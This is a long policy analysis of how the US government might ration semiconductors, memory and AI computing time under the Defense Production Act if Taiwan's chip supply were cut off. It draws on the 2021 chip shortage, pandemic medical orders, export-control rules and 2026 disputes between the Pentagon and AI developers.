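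Even a small cut in data centers' share of memory could make a large difference to other buyers. If data centers take 70 of every 100 units, cutting their share by a tenth gives everyone else 37 units instead of 30, an increase of almost a quarter. If data centers take only 50, the same cut gives everyone else 10 percent more. Some of the gain could come quickly, because data centers also buy ordinary DRAM for their servers. The rest would take months, because finished HBM stacks can't be used in laptops and memory makers would have to start new wafers. An order to make such a cut would also take memory from American companies that the administration has been urging to build data centers.

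## How would a real cutoff differ, and would Washington act differently?

During the shortage, fabs kept shipping chips, but buyers wanted more than the fabs could make. In a cutoff, most of the chips from a major producing region would stop arriving. Losing Taiwan's chips would do the most damage. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cause that loss, and so might a severe earthquake, since Taiwan lies on fault lines.

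### How large would the gap be?

The Department of Commerce's questionnaire showed that demand rose by as much as 17 percent in 2021. If supply had stayed flat, a 17 percent rise would have left about 15 percent of demand unmet, or 17 of every 117 chips wanted. The gap was smaller where chipmakers raised output, as TSMC did for car chips, and much larger for some individual parts.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that losing access to Taiwan would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62 percent and of less advanced chips by 31 percent. If demand didn't change, the shortage would be about four times as large as in 2021 for cutting-edge chips and twice as large for less advanced ones.

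Taiwan's share depends on which chips count as advanced. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites older figures from the research firm TrendForce that put Taiwan's share of capacity at 68 percent for roughly 16 nanometers and below. Its share rises to 80 percent for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the newest nodes need. In January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that 97 percent of high-end chips came from Taiwan. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes that figure as a slight overstatement.

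OECD's *The chip landscape* uses a much broader category, all logic chips below 20 nanometers. In September 2025 Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers of these chips a month, measured in 200-millimeter equivalents, and the United States could process 0.84 million, more than half as much. But much of the US capacity belongs to Intel, whose fabs mainly make Intel's own processors, so it can't quickly replace the chips that TSMC makes for Apple or Nvidia.

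The size of the gap also affects what a priority list can do. Suppose officials guarantee a full supply to the military, hospitals and utilities, and divide the rest evenly among everyone else:

| Protected buyers' normal share of the chips | Others' supply if 15 percent is missing | Others' supply if 62 percent is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 81 percent of normal | 22.5 percent of normal |
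| 40 percent | 75 percent of normal | Nothing, and protected buyers also run slightly short |

In a shortage like that of 2021, officials could have guaranteed chips to a few important buyers while most other customers got somewhat less. After a cutoff, the same guarantee could leave too few chips for other buyers and close much of an industry. Each group added to the priority list would mean less protection for those already on it, so hospitals and utilities would have a reason to oppose carmakers' requests to join.

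### What would it cost?

Published estimates of the loss differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they describe different events. Silicon UK's *US Warns Of Economic Damage If China Invades Taiwan* reports an estimate by Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence. The consulting firm McKinsey made another in 2022, in a confidential report for the Semiconductor Industry Association that Mickle describes. Bloomberg Economics modeled a blockade and a war in February 2026, and TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026) reported newer Bloomberg figures in June.

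| Estimate | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Haines | An invasion stops TSMC's production | $600 billion to $1 trillion a year worldwide, for the first few years |
| McKinsey, 2022 | Taiwan's chips stop arriving | 11 percent of US output and 16 percent of China's |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | A year-long blockade | 5.3 percent of world GDP and 3.2 percent of US GDP |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | A war between the US and China | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world GDP, and 6.6 percent of US GDP |
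| Bloomberg, June 2026 | A war between the US and China | More than 8 percent of world GDP; about $2 trillion for the EU in the first year |

Bloomberg Economics' blockade estimate is a better guide to the cost of losing chips than its war estimate, because the blockade losses come mainly from lost chips. The war scenario also includes a halt to all trade between the United States and China, reduced capacity at ports across East Asia and a sharp fall in financial markets. The blockade would cost the United States an estimated 3.2 percent of GDP, about three times what the White House thought the shortage might have cost in 2021.

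Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories' output falls in line with their supply of chips. Under a blockade, production of smartphones and similar electronics drops by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. Actual losses could be larger, because a product may need one particular chip that only Taiwan makes. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cost the world more than 15 percent of its GDP. Losses could be smaller if companies had large stocks of chips or saved them for their most valuable products, as carmakers did in 2021.

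McKinsey's estimate for the United States covers only the loss of chips, yet it is higher than Bloomberg's estimate for a full war. McKinsey's report is confidential, so outsiders can't check which assumptions explain the difference.

ITIF (2025) estimates that a major disruption would raise the price of logic chips for American manufacturers by 59 percent. That seems too low for a sudden cutoff. A carmaker that can't finish a vehicle without a $3 chip would pay $4.77 for it, so few buyers would drop out at that price.

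Bloomberg Economics considers both war and a full blockade unlikely for now, and expects a real blockade would last well under a year. But at the start, officials would have to decide how fast to use the country's remaining chips without knowing whether Taiwan's fabs would ship again in a month or never.

### How long would stocks last?

McKinsey's report found that many of the biggest American tech companies could operate for several months without supplies from Taiwan, while Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks. Both can be true because large electronics companies can afford more stock than most buyers. In 2021, buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips was less than five days' supply.

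Suppose a company has 90 days' stock of a chip from Taiwan. If an American fab already makes the same chip and starts extra wafers on the first day of a cutoff, the extra chips could take up to 26 weeks to arrive. The company could last that long by using its stock at half the normal rate. If engineers first need a year to adapt the design to another fab, the wait is about 18 months, and the company would have to use its stock at a sixth of the normal rate. A company with five days' stock would have to close in either case.

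For the first few months, then, officials would mostly be dividing existing chips. They would need to know what distributors, chip companies and manufacturers had in their warehouses, and that information goes out of date quickly. They would also have to decide whether to take chips from companies that had stockpiled them. Doing so might keep a hospital supplier running, but if companies expected it, they would have less reason to stockpile.

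### What else would be different?

The scarcest chips in 2021 were old types, and many of the fabs that make them can also make other products. In the OECD's data, this is true of about three-quarters of the fabs that make older logic chips. Advanced fabs are far less flexible, and 96 percent of those that make logic chips below 20 nanometers make nothing else. But officials could not switch a microcontroller fab to making phone processors.

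The damage would also be uneven within the electronics industry. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales. Personal computer makers might lose only 30 to 40 percent of their revenue, because Intel supplies most of their processors. Carmakers get about 18 percent of their chips from Taiwan, so they too would ask for help again.

The military's needs would matter much more than in 2021. According to Pentagon documents cited in GAO's *Defense Production Act* (June 2025), the department puts a priority rating on all its procurement contracts. American fabs and chip companies would therefore have to put military orders ahead of others from the first day, without a new decision by the president. If the United States were fighting over Taiwan, those orders could grow quickly.

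In a blockade or war, China's government would be trying to make American measures fail, whereas nobody was trying to prolong the 2021 shortage. Bloomberg Economics assumes that in a war China would stop its own chip exports, removing 32 percent of the world's capacity for older chips. US officials would also have to be careful about publishing data, since a list of America's scarcest chips would show an enemy where to apply pressure.

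Finally, Washington would have fewer companies to persuade. Its most useful contact in 2021 was TSMC, whose fabs in Taiwan would be unable to ship. Samsung's fabs in South Korea could still supply some leading-edge chips during a blockade, but Washington would be competing with every other government for them, and in a war South Korea's ports might be unusable.

### What did Washington order in the pandemic?

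Washington used the DPA far more forcefully for medical goods than for chips. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020. Less than four weeks later, on April 8, the Department of Health and Human Services announced its first rated contract for ventilators, under which General Motors would build 30,000 for $489.4 million.

GM had already indicated that it would make ventilators whether or not the government required it, Michigan Public (2020) reported. The rating probably helped more with GM's suppliers, because the government could require them to sell parts to GM. GM had until the end of August to deliver, according to a factsheet from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The American Hospital Association's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE* reports that another rated contract called for General Electric, working with Ford, to produce 50,000 ventilators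 by July 13.

Officials also rationed the ventilators they already had. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told states not to expect any until they were within 72 hours of needing them to keep patients alive. A similar rule for chips would send them to the factories closest to shutting down. It would also favor companies that had kept the least stock. That is a smaller problem with ventilators, because states can't delay their patients' need for them.

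By September 2021, agencies had placed 73 priority ratings on medical contracts and orders, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021). Of these, 25 were for goods such as ventilators and respirators, and 48 were for vaccines, treatments, tests and related supplies. Most of the companies GAO interviewed said the ratings had helped them get materials faster. But those companies had benefited from the program, and GAO didn't interview the customers who had to wait.

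Vaccine production shows both the strengths and the limits of rated orders. Bown (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, gives the federal program that used these orders part of the credit for the more than 250 million doses available to Americans by the end of April 2021. Pentagon staff also helped divide scarce inputs among vaccine makers. But Bown argues that the ban on charging more for rated orders may have weakened input suppliers' incentive to add capacity, and that the government should have directly subsidized more of these suppliers. European plants overtook American ones in total output in May 2021.

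### What did the orders displace?

The best-documented case is Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Fierce Pharma reported that the contract manufacturer Catalent canceled the drug's production slots in December 2020 because it had to make vaccines first. About 2,000 patients may have gone without treatment for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. Pfizer warned hospitals that making more vaccine might cause short-term shortages of other drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

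Nobody knows the full extent of such delays. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies can usually track the ratings they place, but can't see whether a company has had to postpone other orders. A chip shortage would make the delays harder to track, because a late chip might stop production several companies further down the supply chain.

Rated companies also competed with each other for supplies. More than ten of them tried to buy meltblown fabric, used in both respirators and ventilators, at the same time. Health officials had to help them find other suppliers and production methods. In a cutoff, makers of missiles, medical scanners and power equipment could similarly compete for the same fab's output.

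Auditors found that the health department's contracting staff had little training in the DPA. FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees, and many of the 26 people who joined them from elsewhere in the government also needed training. The Commerce Department, which would be in charge of chips, placed only 13 ratings of its own from fiscal 2018 to 2024. It knows the rules well but has little recent practice buying in an emergency.

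Allocation was much rarer than rated orders. GAO found only one allocation order in those seven years, issued in April 2020 to control the distribution of scarce medical goods. The health department used it to make two American companies sell it a shipment of imported masks. A footnote in *Mission Critical* (Nicastro, 2024), a congressional analyst's testimony, cites the Pentagon as saying that nobody had used the allocation power since 1974, but the Pentagon may have meant only the systems it uses itself. FEMA officials called the 2020 order an anomaly because earlier ones had covered raw materials and this was the first for finished products. The order is still a useful precedent for chips, which would also be finished goods in warehouses.

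### Could American factories fill the orders?

Respirators and gloves were both scarce in 2020, but only respirators had a large American industry. Before the pandemic, domestic factories made most of the N95 respirators the country needed, mainly for construction and mining. They raised output from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021. Federally funded projects provided over 50 million of the increase, and manufacturers' own investments also contributed.

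The United States made almost none of the nitrile gloves it used, so the government had almost no glove factories to direct under the same law. Agencies began ten projects to expand domestic production between May and September 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, and expected the last of the new capacity by September 2024.

| Good | What American factories could do at the start | What followed |
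|---|---|---|
| Ventilators | Existing makers could share designs with carmakers, whose plants were idle | Rated contracts called for tens of thousands within five months |
| N95 respirators | Met most normal US demand | Output rose sixfold in 14 months |
| Vaccines | Plants existed, but companies had to refit them | More than 250 million doses by April 2021 |
| Nitrile gloves | Made almost none | The country still imported nearly all of them in September 2021 |

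Leading-edge chips fall between respirators and gloves. Intel makes large numbers of processors in the United States, and officials could give some buyers priority. TSMC's Arizona fabs could supply customers whose chips they already make. But Mickle reported in February 2026 that the first Nvidia AI chip from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade could therefore strand that output too. By July 2026, TSMC had raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 fabs and packaging plants, but those under construction would not help in the first months.

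Idle capacity also made the ventilator program easier. Carmakers had closed their plants because of the pandemic, so building ventilators displaced few cars. Chip fabs would probably be full when a cutoff began, so every wafer made for a priority-rated order would displace another customer's.

The government was also the buyer in most of the medical cases. It wanted ventilators and vaccines to use or distribute, so it could sign a contract and put a rating on it. But it rarely wants chips on their own, so to help a carmaker or a scanner company, officials would have to either approve a program that lets private companies place rated orders or buy the chips and resell them.

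Infant formula is the closest match in this respect. In May 2022, about three months after a recall and the closure of a large Abbott factory in Michigan, the Biden administration used the DPA to help formula makers get ingredients ahead of other customers. Nicastro lists formula and natural gas among the goods for which the government has used priority orders to relieve a commercial shortage. These cases make it harder to argue that the law could never have covered chips for civilian products. But American factories normally made nearly all the country's formula, and ingredients such as sugar and vegetable oil are much easier to redirect than wafers.

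Foreign reactions would also matter. In April 2020 the Trump administration used the Act to make 3M send 167 million respirators from its Chinese plants to the United States. Officials could do the same with American chip companies that hold stock in Singapore or Malaysia, though this would not get chips out of a blockaded port. A year later, India's largest vaccine maker and France's president accused Washington of blocking exports of vaccine ingredients. Bown considers the charge factually wrong, but the anger contributed to Washington's decision to remove the ratings for three vaccines. American fabs depend on Dutch machines and Japanese materials, so the United States would have a lot to lose if allies responded to its chip orders with their own restrictions.

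### Has anyone made a plan?

Washington has published no plan for who would get chips first after a cutoff, although a classified one may exist. Its known preparations have mostly been warnings. Officials gave chip executives a classified briefing on Taiwan in autumn 2021. In July 2023 the CIA director and Haines briefed the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. People close to the industry told Mickle that the companies still placed few new orders with American fabs.

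McKinsey wrote its 2022 report partly because of encouragement from the Biden administration. According to Mickle, the report estimated the damage from losing Taiwan's chips, which is easier than deciding which American industries should get whatever chips are left. Commerce didn't say that either of the crisis exercises it planned for 2025 would cover chips. European governments and companies have also begun to discuss contingency plans in private, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

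Officials have an ordinary reason to keep a rationing plan secret, since carmakers who learned that they ranked below hospitals and utilities would lobby to move up and start stockpiling. But officials could do some of the planning in public. In 2008 GAO recommended that several civilian agencies consider approving programs before an emergency, so that they could place ratings quickly. If Commerce and the other agencies involved agreed now that repairs to the power grid and hospital equipment would qualify, officials could spend the first week of a cutoff finding chips instead of arguing about eligibility.

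### Was the shortage a rehearsal?

The argument that Washington would behave as it did in 2021 depends on three premises:

1. **Washington could have directed some chips to civilian buyers in 2021 and 2026, and didn't.** This is true, but the test may have been too easy. Phone makers and data centers kept getting chips in both years, and officials could reasonably hope that the market would adjust. They could not expect that with Taiwan's fabs offline.
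2. **The obstacles would still be there.** Officials would still lack a full picture of companies' orders, industries would still be rivals, and most fabs would still be abroad. However, Washington would have less need to protect its relationship with TSMC, and a phone company would find it much harder to convince a judge that no defense need was at stake.
3. **A worse shortage would not make officials more willing to compel companies.** In 2022 doctors asked for priority chips for breathing machines and got a sympathetic letter from the health department. But two years earlier the same department had placed rated orders for ventilators within weeks.

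The premise about willingness is the weakest. Trump's administration used the Defense Production Act to compel medical suppliers in 2020, and Biden's used it for vaccines and baby formula, yet neither president ordered companies to supply chips to civilian industries. So their restraint on chips didn't come from a general dislike of compulsion. Both acted when the danger to patients or babies was obvious and American factories could respond. A cutoff caused by China would probably create similar pressure to act, though chip inventories might hide the worst effects for weeks.

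The premise about obstacles is more convincing. A president can change policy in a day, but can't build a packaging plant or move a chip design that quickly. The experience with gloves suggests that even a determined government would get little from rated orders where the country has no suitable factories. For chips the country can't make, Washington would have only existing stocks, requests to allies, and subsidies for future production.

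So the shortage shows fairly well what Washington could achieve in a real cutoff, but it is a poor guide to how hard Washington would try. In the pandemic, agencies issued dozens of priority ratings but only one allocation order, which suggests they would again start by putting selected orders first. The military's orders would already have priority, and hospitals and utilities would probably get it within weeks. Officials might also order distributors to sell them particular chips, as they did with masks.

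A plan to divide chips among all civilian industries would probably come much later, because Commerce would have to write it and the president would have to approve the findings behind it. If that took three months and companies kept using chips at the normal rate, a buyer that began with 90 days' supply would have none left to share.

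## Would Washington ration AI chips, and what would that mean for AI developers?

TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators, so developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would stop getting most new ones if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. They would still have the accelerators already running in data centers. Carmakers had no such reserve in 2021, because they couldn't reuse the microcontrollers in finished cars to complete others. A cloud company can reassign an accelerator from one customer to another without touching the hardware. The government could therefore ration time on existing AI chips as well as decide who gets new ones.

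### What would there be to ration?

Most of the supply would be accelerators that cloud companies and AI developers had already installed. Some would be in warehouses, including any waiting for a building or a power connection. Few new ones would arrive, because accelerators made in Arizona may still need packaging in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

Suppose American data centers hold 10 million accelerators and normally receive 400,000 more each month, and a cutoff reduces deliveries to 40,000 a month. If officials took every new accelerator, they would have 480,000 after a year. If they took a tenth of the installed ones, they would have 1 million almost at once. Anyone who wanted a lot of computing power quickly would have to get it from machines that others were already using.

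The shortage would also build up slowly. Suppose that new deliveries only replace the accelerators that fail, and that demand for computing time keeps doubling every year:

| Months after the cutoff | Computing time wanted | Computing time available | Share of demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 3 | 119 | 100 | 16 percent |
| 6 | 141 | 100 | 29 percent |
| 12 | 200 | 100 | 50 percent |

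In a cutoff, factories would start closing when they ran out of chips, but AI services would at first work as well as before. Developers would lose their planned growth. This delay would give officials time to prepare, but would also make it easier to put off a decision. The gap between supply and demand would widen more slowly if higher prices discouraged some users or if engineers found ways to do the same work with fewer chips.

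### How does controlling computing time differ from controlling deliveries?

A data center in Virginia is under American law, unlike most of the fabs that carmakers needed, and its output reaches customers over a network without passing through a port or packaging plant. Officials can also reverse a decision about computing time. If they take 10,000 accelerators for a month but need only 5,000, they can give the rest back.

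Officials would find it harder to check how a company uses computing time than how it uses chips. If they send 1,000 chips to a maker of hospital scanners, they can check that the chips arrived and went into scanners. If they instead give the company the use of 1,000 accelerators for a month, somebody has to check what it runs on them, and the cloud company that owns the machines often can't see that. Computing time also can't be stored, so capacity that officials hold back for an emergency produces nothing unless they lend it out in the meantime.

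Taking chips from a large training run is more awkward than reducing a delivery, because thousands of accelerators have to work on the run together. If a developer is using 50,000 accelerators for a 50-day run and officials take 10,000 at the start, the run will take at least 62 days, and longer if engineers have to reorganize the work. Officials could also let the run finish and then take all 50,000, which would waste less but might be too late for whoever needed them.

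Developers that rent computing power could lose it without receiving an order. Suppose a developer leases 100,000 accelerators from a cloud company, and the Pentagon sends the cloud company a rated order for 20,000. The cloud company would have to fill the order, and it could take all 20,000 from that developer. The Defense Production Act (DPA) would protect the cloud company from having to pay damages. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so they might well cut a rival's supply before their own researchers'. A developer that owned its data centers would at least receive the order directly and could contest it.

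### Could the DPA cover computing time?

The *Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), as amended, lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which seems to cover computing time. It defines facilities to include all types of buildings and services relating to their use, except for farms, places of worship and private homes. A data center is a building, and renting out the machines inside it is arguably a service relating to its use.

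If a court agreed, the Commerce Department could adapt its three kinds of allocation order:

- With a set-aside, it could make a cloud company reserve a tenth of its accelerator hours for rated orders.
- With a directive, it could make a developer pause a training run.
- With an allotment, it could cap the share of hours that went to a use such as generating videos.

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers the government's right to have its orders filled first well established, and notes that agencies already use it to buy software and IT services. But he describes the allocation power and the power to make a company accept new work as largely untested.

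The main dispute is whether a company can be made to supply something it doesn't normally sell. Federal emergency officials have said it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it didn't. Commerce's rules on refusing rated orders partly support him, though the department can override them. An order for ordinary cloud time from a company that rents out accelerators would therefore be easy to defend. But a developer that uses all its accelerators itself could object that it sells access to AI models and has never rented out machines.

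A plan to divide up all the country's AI computing would also face an objection under the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when officials claim vast powers from vague wording. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, and that its wording lets the president use the allocation power "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

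The Act requires a president to make findings about a scarce "material" before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. This requirement might not protect civilian users much, because a government lawyer could argue that computing time is a service and needs no such finding. But the Act's definition of materials also covers services ancillary to their use, and a cloud company could argue that renting out an accelerator is such a service. No court seems to have settled the question.

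*A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists computational capacity, hardware, data and talent among the things AI depends on. It describes a law that can prioritize their use as an important national security tool, but suggests that the allocation power might be better kept for an emergency. Losing Taiwan's chip supply would surely be such an emergency.

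### Has Washington started to put American buyers first?

In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that makes meeting American buyers' needs a condition for selling some AI chips to China. The rule was meant to allow more exports. President Trump had announced in December that China could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful accelerator one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Before the rule, officials presumed they would refuse licenses for chips of this class. They now decide case by case, if the exporter meets several conditions.

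The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes three conditions about supply:

- **No delay.** The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that the sale won't delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- **No diverted production.** Making the chips for China must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for American users.
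- **A cap.** The computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of what the company has shipped to American users of the same product.

The cap would be little use in a cutoff because it counts all chips shipped since the product went on sale. If a company had delivered 1 million H200s to Americans, it could send 500,000 to China even if American deliveries had since stopped. The ban on delays would matter much more. With American customers waiting for almost every chip, an exporter could hardly certify that a sale to China would not delay any American orders, though it might argue that a year's wait had become normal.

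Officials justified these conditions on national security grounds, so the rule is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to keep other scarce chips in the United States. However, it does not set priorities among American buyers. It has also applied to fewer and fewer sales, because *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

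The GAIN AI Act, sponsored in 2025 by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have put a similar priority into law. According to Mondaq, exporters of advanced chips would have had to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American requests and didn't expect the export to create one. The requirement would have applied only to sales to "countries of concern", such as China, so buyers in France or Japan would not have had to wait behind Americans.

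Supporters of the GAIN AI Act wanted to stop American companies from having to wait behind Chinese technology giants for chips. The bill would make chip sellers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Opponents thought it would do more harm than good. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that it would also restrict older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* criticizes the certification requirement.

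Over-ordering, a familiar problem from the chip shortage, can distort the backlog test. Suppose a company can make 100,000 accelerators and American customers need 90,000, which leaves 10,000 for export. If one American customer orders 15,000 more than it needs, the company has a backlog and can't export any. The customer might do this to build up stock or to keep chips away from a foreign competitor.

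The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but the House version omitted it. The White House opposed the act, and Nvidia lobbied against it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had urged Republican senators to drop it. By December, negotiators were not expected to include it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), and they left it out.

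Congress turned to other measures in 2026. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three that were headed for the next defense bill, and the GAIN AI Act was not among them. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval they needed to join the bill, which Congress has yet to pass:

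| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Has Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those from the Netherlands and Japan |

A sales ban keeps chips from China without giving any American buyer a claim on them. The tracking requirement could be more useful for rationing, because officials would learn where advanced chips are. Nvidia has also said it will require its foreign "neocloud" customers, companies that specialize in renting out accelerators, to use software that can track processors for US government audits, so Washington could know more about accelerators in countries such as Malaysia than about those in the United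 States.

### How has Washington used its powers on AI developers?

Officials came closest to knowing where America's computing power was in October 2023, when President Biden used the DPA's survey power in Executive Order 14110. Developers of the most powerful AI models had to report on their training runs, safety tests and how they protected their models. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In a cutoff, officials could have used that information to decide whom to call. Republicans criticized the reporting duty as overreach, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

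A year later his administration threatened to go much further. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted all the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree, and threatened to use the DPA if he didn't.

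Rozenshtein thought the legal outcome depended on what Hegseth demanded. If Hegseth wanted the same model without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, this would look much more like an order for a new product, and would also raise the question of whether a company's training choices count as protected speech. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government on the contractual limits, but Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the issue, said neither side had "a slam dunk."

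The Pentagon then used a different power. On February 27 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a procurement law meant for products an adversary might sabotage, according to the anonymous *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*. As Rozenshtein had pointed out, it is hard to call a company a supply-chain risk and also claim that the country can't be defended without it. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

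Export controls had a faster effect. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but developers could reasonably conclude they needed the government's consent.

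In these disputes, officials wanted to know what developers were building or to control how people used it. None of the disputes was about scarce chips, but they make it harder to assume that Washington would be as hesitant with AI developers as it was with chipmakers. Within five months in 2026, officials threatened one AI developer with the DPA, designated it a security risk and took its best models off the market.

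### Market rationing with informal pressure

If officials responded as they did to the shortages of 2021 and 2026, prices and existing contracts would determine who got computing time, and officials would intervene only through phone calls. This would require no new law or allocation plan, and they could do it even if Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse.

Baker and Rozenshtein both give reasons to expect this kind of pressure. Baker observes that the government can get results through consultation just by having a power available. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth's threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. In 2021, Commerce's threat to compel answers from chipmakers worked in much the same way, and OpenAI's limited release suggests that a request can now be enough.

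Small developers would suffer most. Suppose a startup spends $300 million a year renting accelerators at $3 an hour each, enough to run about 11,400 of them all year. If a cutoff tripled the rent to $9, the startup could afford only about 3,800. A rival that signed a five-year lease before the cutoff would still pay $3, and could make a large profit by renting some of its accelerators to the startup. Universities and public agencies with fixed budgets would face the same problem as the startup.

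Informal pressure could help a hospital or a power company that officials knew about. It would probably do little for a small developer, since the cloud companies would have many better-connected customers to satisfy. This outcome is most likely in the first weeks, when existing services would still be running and few people would see an emergency in AI.

### Priority for defense work

The Pentagon would not have to wait for a general shortage of computing time, because its contracts already carry priority ratings. The administration has also shown that it will use the Act when military supplies run low, as it did in June 2026 after the war with Iran had depleted American stocks of interceptor missiles and other munitions (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026).

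Even a large increase in military use might reduce other users' computing time less than the cutoff itself would. In the example above, users want 200 units of computing time after a year and only 100 are available, so on average they get half of what they want. If defense work gets 15 units first, everyone else gets 85 of the 185 units they want, or 46 percent. If defense work and other protected uses get 50 units first, everyone else gets only a third of what they want.

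Rationing would burden some developers more than others, so they would have a strong incentive to be on the protected list. A developer whose next model was part of an approved defense program could place rated orders and get computing time and the few new accelerators before its rivals. By February 2026 several leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. These companies would be well placed to ask for such priority, but Anthropic would not, because it is a designated supply-chain risk.

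Disputes about how the military may use AI would also return. A developer could try to keep its limits on weapons and surveillance by arguing that they are among its usual terms of sale. The Pentagon could avoid that argument by ordering computing time from a cloud company and running another developer's model on it. The first developer would then lose computing power to a use it had refused to support.

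If a cutoff lasted more than a month or two, priority for defense work would probably be the main form of rationing for AI, with hospitals and utilities also given priority. This would require Congress to keep the DPA in force, and agencies to approve programs and train staff to place the orders. Some military work also needs secure buildings and cleared staff, so not every data center could take it. These obstacles are much smaller than those to building a fab.

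### Direct control of AI developers

Some forecasters expect the government to take charge of AI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington would be running some kind of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with AI companies. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a version of events in which the president uses the DPA to shut down rival companies' most advanced projects and move most of their computing power to the leading developer.

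Both forecasts rest on the idea that AI will become so powerful that no government could leave it to private companies. Neither depends on a chip cutoff, but a cutoff would strengthen the case for concentrating computing power. While new accelerators keep arriving, officials can help a favored developer grow by giving it more of them. Once deliveries stop, that developer can grow quickly only if someone else gives up machines. If the cutoff were part of a conflict with China, officials might also think it too wasteful for five companies to each train a similar model.

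Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, an unsigned overview, argues that overlapping laws already give Washington "extraordinary power" over AI infrastructure that American companies own. But some of the laws it names would do little to help ration chips. The CLOUD Act and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act help the government get data but don't let it decide who uses an accelerator. The emergency economic powers law works mainly against foreign parties, so rationing would depend mostly on the DPA.

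The DPA probably would not authorize outright nationalization, since its requisition power lapsed in 1953. A president could try to get a similar result with allocation orders that assign all of a company's computing time to a government project. The company would sue within days, arguing that the order was effectively a seizure, and it might win, as the steel companies did against Truman. To avoid that legal risk, a president would need a new law from Congress or the companies' agreement.

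The government could also buy shares in an AI developer, as it did with Intel, though its Intel shares gave it little say over daily operations. A controlling stake in a leading AI developer would cost far more. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill to renew the DPA would also limit the Act's use for equity investments.

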